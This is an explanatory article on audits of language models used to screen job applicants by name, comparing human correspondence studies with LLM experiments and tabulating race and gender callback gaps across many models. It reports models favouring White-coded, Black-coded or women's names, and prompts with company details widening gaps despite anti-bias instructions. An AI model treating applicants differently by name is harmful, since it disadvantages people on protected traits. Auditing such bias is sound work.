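# Name-based disparate treatment in decisions made by language model agents

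## How correspondence studies work and how they are applied to language models

Name-based disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of the race, ethnicity or religion that their name suggests. To test a language model for it, researchers give the model two copies of a job application that differ only in the applicant's name and ask it to decide on each. If the model keeps inviting Greg Baker to interview and turning down Jamal Jones, only the name can explain the difference.

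A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to the instructions and documents a user gives it. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task, such as screening applications, so that its output triggers or shapes an action. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) lists job screening, credit recommendations and patient triage among the tasks such agents now perform. Figures on how widely employers use them come mostly from company surveys. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a survey by the website Resume Builder in which half of managers reported using AI to inform decisions about their own staff, including promotions, raises and dismissals. The figure does not show how often the model's output decides the outcome or how often a person overrules it.

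### The method, step by step

In a correspondence study, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the outcomes. British researchers were using the method on employers by 1970. It avoids a problem with ordinary employment data. Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in a survey may have looked quite different to the person hiring. An older alternative was to send pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are the same, and the actors knew the purpose of the study.

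In the best-known correspondence study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service.

To build the applications, the researchers took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each one for the other city in the study by replacing its schools and employers with local ones. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group, then widened the difference by adding qualifications such as a certificate or a foreign language to the stronger ones.

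Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were much more common among Black babies than White babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would guess, and dropped names that respondents did not read as intended. Maurice and Jerome, for example, are distinctively Black names by frequency, but many people do not perceive them that way. Names that pass a check like this are "Black-coded" or "White-coded", meaning that people associate them with a group, whatever the identity of anyone who has them.

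The third step is to assign the names at random. For most advertisements, the researchers picked four suitable résumés, two better and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-coded name and the other a White-coded name. They then recorded whether the employer phoned or emailed to offer an interview. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail line.

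Last, they compared the rates by calculating the callback gap, which is the positive-decision rate for White-coded names minus the rate for the comparison group, in percentage points. A positive gap favours White-coded names. In a strict matched pair, the two applications differ only in the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé twice without risking discovery, so they assigned names at random, and across the experiment the same résumé sometimes went out under a Black-coded name and sometimes under a White-coded one.

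### What human employers did

Half of the 4,870 résumés carried White-coded names and drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for the half with Black-coded names. Bertrand and Mullainathan equate this gap of 3.20 points, or 50% more callbacks for White-coded names, with about eight additional years of work experience. Improving the résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-coded names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-coded names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

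Most employers treated the applicants equally, mainly because 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. The whole gap comes from the employers who treated them differently, of whom 111 favoured White-coded names and 46 favoured Black-coded ones. Experiments on models measure the gap in the same way. Researchers count discordant pairs, which are matched pairs in which the two applications receive different decisions. A model that rejects or accepts every application produces no discordant pairs.

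Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger correspondence study between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They normally sent each job four pairs of applications, with one Black-coded and one White-coded name in each pair, and waited a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White-coded names and 23.0% of those with Black-coded names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other features of the applications.

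The gaps in the two experiments are similar in percentage points but very different in proportional terms, 50% against 9%, because the large companies contacted applicants nearly three times as often overall. Kline and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of recent US experiments in which White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, so their own proportional figure is relatively low. A reader who compares a model with "the human gap" needs to know which of these numbers is meant.

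The gap also varies considerably between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-coded applicants lost. Kline and colleagues classified 23 companies as discriminating against Black-coded names, and expected no more than about one in twenty of those findings to be wrong.

The evidence on religion is thinner and mostly European. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, in which three economists at Ghent University summarize meta-studies, reports that Muslim applicants receive on average 23% fewer positive responses and applicants of Middle Eastern and North African descent 41% fewer. The two groups overlap, and the same names often signal both, so neither figure isolates the effect of religion.

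One French experiment tried to separate the effect of religion from that of ethnic origin by holding origin fixed. *This book documents bias against African Muslims in France* (Dionne, 2017) is an interview with Claire Adida, who designed the experiment with David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort. Two of their three fictitious applicants shared the Senegalese surname Diouf. Khadija Diouf, with a Muslim first name, received callbacks 8% of the time, and Marie Diouf, with a Catholic one, 27%. Aurélie Ménard, with a typically French name, received callbacks 21% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from Marie's rate. These results suggest that French recruiters penalised religion rather than African origin. But the researchers also gave Khadija work and volunteering experience with Muslim organisations, and Marie the Christian equivalent, so the 19-point difference between them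 reflects the combined effect of the name and the activities.

A later trial by Valfort for the French think tank Institut Montaigne suggests that the activities listed in an application matter a lot. She answered 6,231 bookkeeping vacancies with applications from fictitious candidates of Lebanese origin, and signalled religion by first name, by school or mother tongue, and by outside activities. Institut Montaigne reports callback rates of 20.8% for practising Catholics, 15.8% for practising Jews and 10.4% for practising Muslims. Practising Muslims with outstanding applications had a lower callback rate (13.2%) than practising Catholics with ordinary ones (17.2%). When the applicants appeared secular, the gap between Catholics and Muslims was 3.2 points instead of 10.4. Researchers who change only the name in an experiment on a language model should therefore not expect to reproduce the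 larger French gaps.

### Putting a model in the employer's place

Separate requests to a language model share no memory unless someone supplies it, so researchers can show the same model both applications in a matched pair and repeat this thousands of times. A recruiter who has read one application cannot read it afresh under another name. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models and put the cost of their complete experiment at less than ten dollars per model. Studies of human recruiters needed months of work and could send only a few applications to each vacancy.

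Submitting the same application repeatedly also shows how much a model's decisions vary by chance, which field experiments on people cannot easily measure. Most models choose their words partly at random, so identical applications may receive different decisions. A difference between two names means little unless it exceeds this variation, called the noise floor. The variation can be large. One model that Morla and colleagues tested gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated, identical requests.

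Bertrand and Mullainathan observed decisions that real employers were making anyway, through their own processes. Researchers testing a language model no longer have a real employer to observe, so they have to design the decision process themselves, starting with the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, shows how many choices this involves.

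For one correspondence study of language models, researchers obtained real applications for teaching jobs at a Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408 applications for a model to rate. Besides changing the name at the top, they had to replace pronouns and titles throughout, mask mentions of a husband or wife, and assign each applicant one of three large, diverse Texas universities, since the original college might have revealed the applicant's race.

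The researchers used a statistical model to rank names from North Carolina's voter file by how strongly they indicated a given race and gender, and took the top twenty for each group. They then asked the language models to state the applicants' race and gender, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had asked people in Chicago. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The weaker models sometimes refused or gave nonsensical answers, but when they did name a race or gender, it closely matched the intended one.

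The prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript. It asked the model for a written summary and several ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation. As far as Gaebler and colleagues know, the district uses no such system. They thought employers would probably start using such systems soon, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiment measures the behaviour of a tool they built themselves.

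The output format matters as much as the wording, because a rating has to be converted into a decision and the choice of cut-off can change the result. When Gaebler and colleagues ran the unaltered applications through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and counted only a 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. Counting a 4 or a 5 as a pass reversed the order, and counting a 3 or higher made the pass rates almost equal. The estimates were imprecise, and differences between the real applicants may explain part of the gaps, but all three comparisons used the same ratings. Morla and colleagues ask the model for a yes-or-no decision as well as a score from 0 to 100, and let it draw its own line between yes and no.

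No one can say which prompt is the right one, so a careful study tries several. Gaebler and colleagues produced four rewordings by having a model translate the prompt into a foreign language and back. In other runs, they dropped the written summary, removed the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Women and minority candidates still received slightly higher ratings under all of these changes. The researchers ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, and they note that other studies of models from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction.

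A finding of no gap also needs checking. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A system that gives everyone much the same score will treat names equally but be useless for hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had a safeguard against this problem: it used résumés of two quality levels, and the better ones brought more callbacks. A test of a model needs a similar check.

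Equal treatment of names also does not rule out unequal treatment based on other information. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could often infer an applicant's race and gender even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. A model that ignored names but marked applicants down for other signs of their race would pass a correspondence study.

### What a name conveys besides ethnicity

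Because a correspondence study assigns names at random, it shows that the name caused the difference, but not which of the name's associations caused it. "Lakisha" may suggest a Black woman, but it may also suggest a poor family or simply be unfamiliar. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis has raised this problem with the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, which matters for research on language models because later studies keep reusing those names.

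Morla and colleagues took many of their White-coded and Black-coded first names from that list. Unusually for a study of language models, they also asked people how they perceived the names. Ten volunteers each rated 30 names without seeing an application. They identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3% of ratings. They rated Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never rated White-coded names that way. They perceived Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and never perceived the other names as foreign-born. On a five-point familiarity scale, Black-coded names averaged 3.01 and the other two groups averaged 3.95.

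The panel was small, and the researchers recruited the volunteers themselves. Ten raters judged ten Black-coded names, giving 100 ratings, so the 56% could change considerably with different raters. The direction of the difference is harder to doubt because the difference was so large. Language models asked to rate the same names disagreed far more about status. One rated Black-coded names as lower-status 93% of the time, while another never did. A name may therefore strongly signal class to one model and barely signal it to another, even when both identify the race correctly.

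Class does not appear to explain the callback gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, although the names differed by class as well as race. Among the female names, 91.7% of mothers of White babies had finished high school, against 61.0% of mothers of Black babies. If employers were reacting to class, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each racial group. Instead, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups of race and sex. Aisha, for example, had one of the highest figures for mothers' education among the Black-coded female names but the lowest callback rate, at 2.2%. A good address also did not help Black-coded applicants more than White-coded ones, though it should have if employers were mainly worried about background.

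This evidence is useful but weak, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Kline and colleagues used far more applications and found no detectable difference in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex. They concluded that distinctive names mainly convey race and gender. But both tests compare Black-coded names with one another, so they would give the same result if employers assumed that everyone with a Black-coded name came from a poor family.

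A better approach is to measure how people perceive names before choosing which to use. For *Different names, different discrimination?*, a study of 3,753 matched pairs of rental enquiries in Flanders, researchers surveyed perceptions of 60 Belgian, Polish and Moroccan names. They then chose 24 that signalled origin clearly and differed, within each group, in perceived religiosity, social class and education. With such names, an experimenter can test whether a Moroccan name that sounds middle-class fares better than one that does not. The names in AgentFairBench do not allow that comparison, so Morla and colleagues describe any gap they find as a response to everything a name signals.

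How much this matters depends partly on the legal claim. In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Kline and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) accused a retail chain of disparate treatment after staff at two shops told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

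Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The same agency alleged disparate impact that year against a trucking company, arguing that the company's physical abilities test put women at a disadvantage.

The four-fifths rule, a common screen for disparate impact, flags a possible problem when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Pooled across employers, the rate for Black-coded names was 67% of the rate for White-coded names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 92% in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Regulators would apply the rule to one employer's real applicants, whose qualifications may differ by group. A correspondence study holds qualifications equal, so it tests more directly for disparate treatment.

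A name can signal several traits at once, which makes it hard to show that a decision was made "because of" race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not social class. If a model marks down a Hispanic-coded name because it suggests a foreign birthplace, it is still acting on a protected characteristic, national origin. If it marks down a Black-coded name because it suggests poverty, a defendant can at least argue that race was not the reason. Kline and colleagues doubt that this argument would help an employer much, because they expect courts to treat an appeal to the supposed productivity of people with Black-coded names as a pretext. Their prediction is about human employers and does not settle how the law would treat a model's decision. A gap between the results for Greg and Jamal shows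 that the name changed the decision. Race is the most likely reason, but to rule out class, an experimenter would have to vary race and class separately, using names that people have already rated for both.

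## Fourteen models given a Fortune 500 hiring test

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles Kline and colleagues' experiment on large US employers. They showed fourteen models fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at the same kinds of company and had each model decide who should get a phone interview. The only model from 2023 favoured White-coded names by about as much as the human recruiters had. None of the thirteen later models did, and seven of them clearly favoured Black-coded names.

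### How the test worked

Gao and colleagues took 6,007 real job postings from the labour-market data firm Revelio Labs and matched the mix of companies to the Fortune 500 employers in the field experiment. They identified entry-level jobs by title words such as "assistant" or "coordinator". The models saw the company name, job title, location and posting date, but no job description.

For each posting, the researchers built four matched pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The names came from the lists used by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. Removing incomplete records left 6,006 postings and 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 applications for each model to judge.

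Each model received the paired applications one at a time. Gao and colleagues prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that the model would always give its most probable answer. This removes most of the random variation in answers but perhaps not all of it, because models that run on a provider's servers can answer identical requests differently even at temperature zero. The paper reports no repeat runs that would show how often this happened.

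### One result by hand

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White-coded name, and in 443 it accepted only the one with the Black-coded name. The callback gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The other 22,628 pairs affect the overall acceptance rate but not the gap. A pair in which both candidates succeed adds one acceptance to each group, and a pair in which both fail adds nothing to either. If *a* is the number of pairs in which both succeed, the acceptance rate is (*a* + 953) / 24,024 for White-coded names and (*a* + 443) / 24,024 for Black-coded names. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels *a*.

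McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the race that a name suggests made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, one would expect about 698 heads, give or take 19 or so. The count of 953 is 255 too high. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is:

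(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and a value above 10.83 about one time in a thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 185.6.

The test treats the pairs as independent, but every posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled the postings 2,000 times, keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

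A gap of this size is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but it means something different here because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all applications. Candidates with Black-coded names were accepted about 98% as often as those with White-coded names, but they were also about a quarter more likely to be rejected. With so many applicants accepted, an employer would need a further step to choose among them.

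### The thirteen later models

The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for all fourteen models. A positive callback gap favours White-coded names, and a positive gender gap favours men.

| Model | Released | Yes rate | Only White-coded name accepted | Only Black-coded name accepted | Callback gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
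| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
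| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The yes rates come from the race test. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.

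All thirteen later models lean towards Black-coded names, but some of these gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. Testing many models also increases the risk of false alarms. If none of the fourteen had a real gap, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.36%. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast pass the ordinary threshold but not the stricter one. Seven later models pass both: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.1. GPT-3.5-turbo also passes both, but its gap is in the opposite direction.

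Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap. It accepted White-coded names about 93% as often as Black-coded names, well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

Names may have affected individual applicants even where a model shows no significant gap between groups. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split almost evenly, and McNemar's statistic is only about 0.5. The model accepted 13% of applications, and more than two in five of the accepted candidates had a rejected twin with the same record. Either leftover randomness or reactions to particular names that cancel out across the two groups could explain this.

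For the gender test, Gao and colleagues compared men's and women's names of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models with results favoured women, and nine of them still did after the correction. The most extreme was Claude 3 Haiku, which showed no clear race gap but accepted men only about 79% as often as women, just below the four-fifths threshold.

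### Which systems the result covers

Gao and colleagues used only one prompt, so they did not test how much different wording would change the results. They also turned off reasoning, the working-out that some models do before they answer, for GPT-5.4-mini. Its null result therefore applies only to answers given without reasoning, and an employer might well leave reasoning on. All the names are Black-coded or White-coded, so the study provides no evidence on Hispanic, Asian or Muslim applicants.

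The panel includes several large Chinese models, but most of its OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models are small or cheap ones, with names like "mini", "Haiku" and "flash". An employer with thousands of applications to sort might plausibly choose these. Their results are a poor guide to how the same companies' strongest models would behave, especially since the two Llama models, which differ greatly in size, gave such different results.

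GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kind of candidates. Most other models had similar rates in both. Until someone explains the difference, this model's null result on race deserves little weight.

### Did other early models favour White-coded names?

Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. They can show that it differs from its successors on their test, but not that models in general changed direction. That depends on how other early models behaved, and the older audits found conflicting results.

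An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, tested five models that were available in 2023: GPT-3.5, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2. They asked each model to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application, without specifying the outcome, and collected more than two million replies. Besides the name, the prompts included at most a job title and a line about the applicant's qualifications. Acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.60 to 3.78 percentage points, depending on the model, and Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rates in many settings.

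Averaging the men's and women's callback rates gives each model's gap between White-coded and Black-coded names. The middle-sized Llama 2 favours White-coded names by about 0.8 points and GPT-3.5 by 0.4. The largest Llama 2 favours Black-coded names by about 1.0, and the smallest Llama 2 and Mistral-7b each do so by 0.5. On this task, at least, the 2023 models did not all favour the same group, so there was no common direction for later models to reverse.

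Even GPT-3.5 behaved differently in different audits. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had it give scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 randomly generated résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. With a passing score of 80, which about 35% of applicants would reach, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The preference for women is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo.

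The team later added four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all four scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below White men. This is hard to reconcile with a general shift towards Black-coded names in 2024. The difference may arise because Gao and colleagues pool men and women in their race results. A penalty for Black men could disappear in that average if Black women gained enough.

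By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates slightly higher than White ones in the teaching applications described in the previous section. For the published study they tested eleven models, all released by July 2024. They report in their *Supplemental Material* that the resulting differences in hiring rates were a few percentage points and that they used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name, and Gao and colleagues do not specify a version, so the two teams may have tested different ones.

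Differences between model versions cannot fully explain why audits disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening audits of the June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. Differences in task and wording must explain some of the disagreement.

Even newer models can favour White names when the task changes. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4 to 42 prompts that asked for a number, such as a price to offer for a used car or a starting salary for a new lawyer. In most scenarios, White men's names got the best results and Black women's names the worst. The pattern was similar in GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt supplied a relevant figure, such as the candidate's previous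 salary. These results do not directly contradict a yes-or-no screening test, because a salary offer comes after the decision to hire, but they do show that models since 2024 do not favour Black-coded names on every task.

The most lopsided result comes from a different kind of system, the embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. A screening program can then pick the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) studied three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The selection significantly favoured White-coded names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%.

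The 85.1% is how often a significant difference favoured White-coded names. It does not measure the size of the advantage, so it cannot be compared with a gap of two or three points. It also depends on how the names were matched for frequency. The White-coded names were more common in ordinary text than the Black-coded ones, roughly in line with population shares. When Wilson and Caliskan matched the names differently, the race favoured in most tests could change.

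### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a pro-White pattern in the text they learned from, that developers then overcorrected, so that models favored minority candidates, and that better methods have since brought models closer to equal treatment. The overcorrection would have happened in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave, including not to discriminate. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had already offered the hypothesis that post-training caused the minority advantage they found.

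Gao and colleagues tested finished models and did not change how any of them were trained. OpenAI's models went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini, which fits the post-training explanation well. But many other things changed between those releases, and GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so its result does not show what an uncorrected model would do. Meta's sequence, from −3.01 in Llama-3.1-8B to −0.16 in Llama-3.3-70B, covers only four months and compares a small model with one almost nine times its size.

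Outside OpenAI, the race results give little support to the idea that the methods then matured. Anthropic's gap widened from −0.35 to −0.70, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. The average lean towards Black-coded names was 1.03 points for the four models of 2024, 0.53 for the five of 2025 and 0.86 for the four of 2026. The gender results fit the idea better. The average lean towards women fell from 2.26 points in the 2024 models to 0.34 in the 2026 models, though Claude 3 Haiku accounts for much of the drop.

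Gao and colleagues also point out that models with larger race gaps tend to have larger gender gaps in the same direction, as one would expect if the same mechanism caused both. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but roughly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates about fivefold. Across all the post-trained models, Black candidates were selected 8% more often than White candidates with the same qualifications. This is good evidence that post-training can produce a preference like the one Gao and colleagues found, though Wang and colleagues stated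 each candidate's race outright instead of signalling it by name.

The results fit less well with the idea that post-training overcorrected a pro-White pattern, because the models already leaned slightly towards Black candidates on average before post-training. Qualifications also had almost no effect on their decisions at that stage, and post-training raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Some of the increase in the race effect may therefore come from the models learning to respond to the contents of the application.

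*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made a similar comparison before and after post-training, using names from Kline and colleagues' list. Its ten models had to choose between two candidates. The main shift it reports after post-training concerns age rather than race. The selection rate of older candidates fell by 3.6 points on average, and it fell in eight of the ten models.

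Wang and colleagues also found that post-training more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. This result and the one on age both count against the idea that developers taught models to favour all disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. In its safety examples, material advocating equality for disabled people was 40% less common than similar material about race. Models may learn to favour the groups that this material mentions most, but the data of one model family cannot establish that for the others.

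## Adding a real employer's details to the prompt

Gao and colleagues' prompts told each model little about the employer beyond its name. A company setting up its own screening tool would probably add more, such as a description of its culture or a demand for only the best applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such details can produce gaps in interview rates even when the prompt forbids discrimination. Models that had treated Black-coded and White-coded names almost equally without them showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points once they were added. The gaps favoured Black-coded names over White-coded ones and women's names over men's.

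### An instruction that seemed to be enough

Earlier work suggested that a sentence or two in the prompt could remove most bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, including job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants. They had a language model write the cases, each about a paragraph long, and then varied the person's age, race and gender, either by stating all three outright or by giving an age and a name.

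The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" rather than counting its answers. They converted this to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Their discrimination score is a group's log-odds minus those of a 60-year-old White man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% probability of yes to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and disfavoured people over 60. When only a name signalled race, the advantage for non-White groups was much smaller, and for Black-coded names it was no longer statistically significant.

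Tamkin and colleagues told the model that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to decide as if the person's protected characteristics had been removed from the file. Either instruction cut the average score to about 0.15, enough to move a 50% chance to only 54%. The new answers correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was still distinguishing between cases. The researchers warned that the results could change if people gave a model longer documents, such as résumés.

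### The same kind of instruction, with a company added

Karvonen and Marks used 120 real résumés of information technology workers from a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues, minus nine that were very long. Each résumé appeared under Black-coded and White-coded names, male and female, and the model decided whether to interview the candidate. Each racial group's interview rate is therefore based on about 222 decisions per instruction, and one changed decision moves it by almost half a percentage point.

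Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias:

1. a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, with a request not to be biased against political orientations;
2. a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision in either direction, because the company would face legal consequences;
3. a request to check for hidden assumptions, and to ask whether a requirement that the applicant lacks is truly necessary or might exclude protected groups;
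4. a long statement on fair hiring, which warns that a model may favour one group with good intentions and that this is also bias.

The researchers ran each instruction separately and mostly report the average of the four gaps. They compared a bare prompt with one that said Meta was hiring for mid-level technology jobs and included a long passage from the company's careers page. The table gives the averages, calculated from their published rates. Negative gaps favour Black-coded names or women.

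| Model | Yes rate, bare prompt | Yes rate, Meta prompt | Callback gap, bare prompt | Callback gap, Meta prompt | Gender gap, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −1.9 | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | +0.7 | −10.3 | −2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | −1.1 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | −0.5 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | −1.1 | −6.6 | −6.1 |
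| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | −0.5 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The bare test was less reassuring on gender than on race, because GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even before the researchers added company details.

The averages also don't show how widely results varied between instructions. With the Meta prompt, Mistral's callback gap was −4.1 under Tamkin and colleagues' warning and −13.0 to −14.9 under the other three instructions. Gemini's gap was larger with the same warning (−10.8) than with the plain legal reminder (−6.3), so an employer could not have picked the best wording for one model from another model's results.

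These results limit how far Tamkin and colleagues' finding applies. An instruction that works on short descriptions may fail on a résumé with a company profile attached. The results do not show that instructions are useless, because every company prompt contained one. The gaps might have been larger without it, or the mention of race might have contributed to them.

### Why would a company profile matter?

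To test whether the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted it from the prompt and reran the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size. A profile of the software company Palantir, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps favouring Black and female candidates.

Another possibility is that the company prompt made the models stricter. In the bare test they accepted between 75% and 95% of applications, which left few borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision. Among the four open-weight models, the two whose acceptance rates fell most also developed the largest race gaps.

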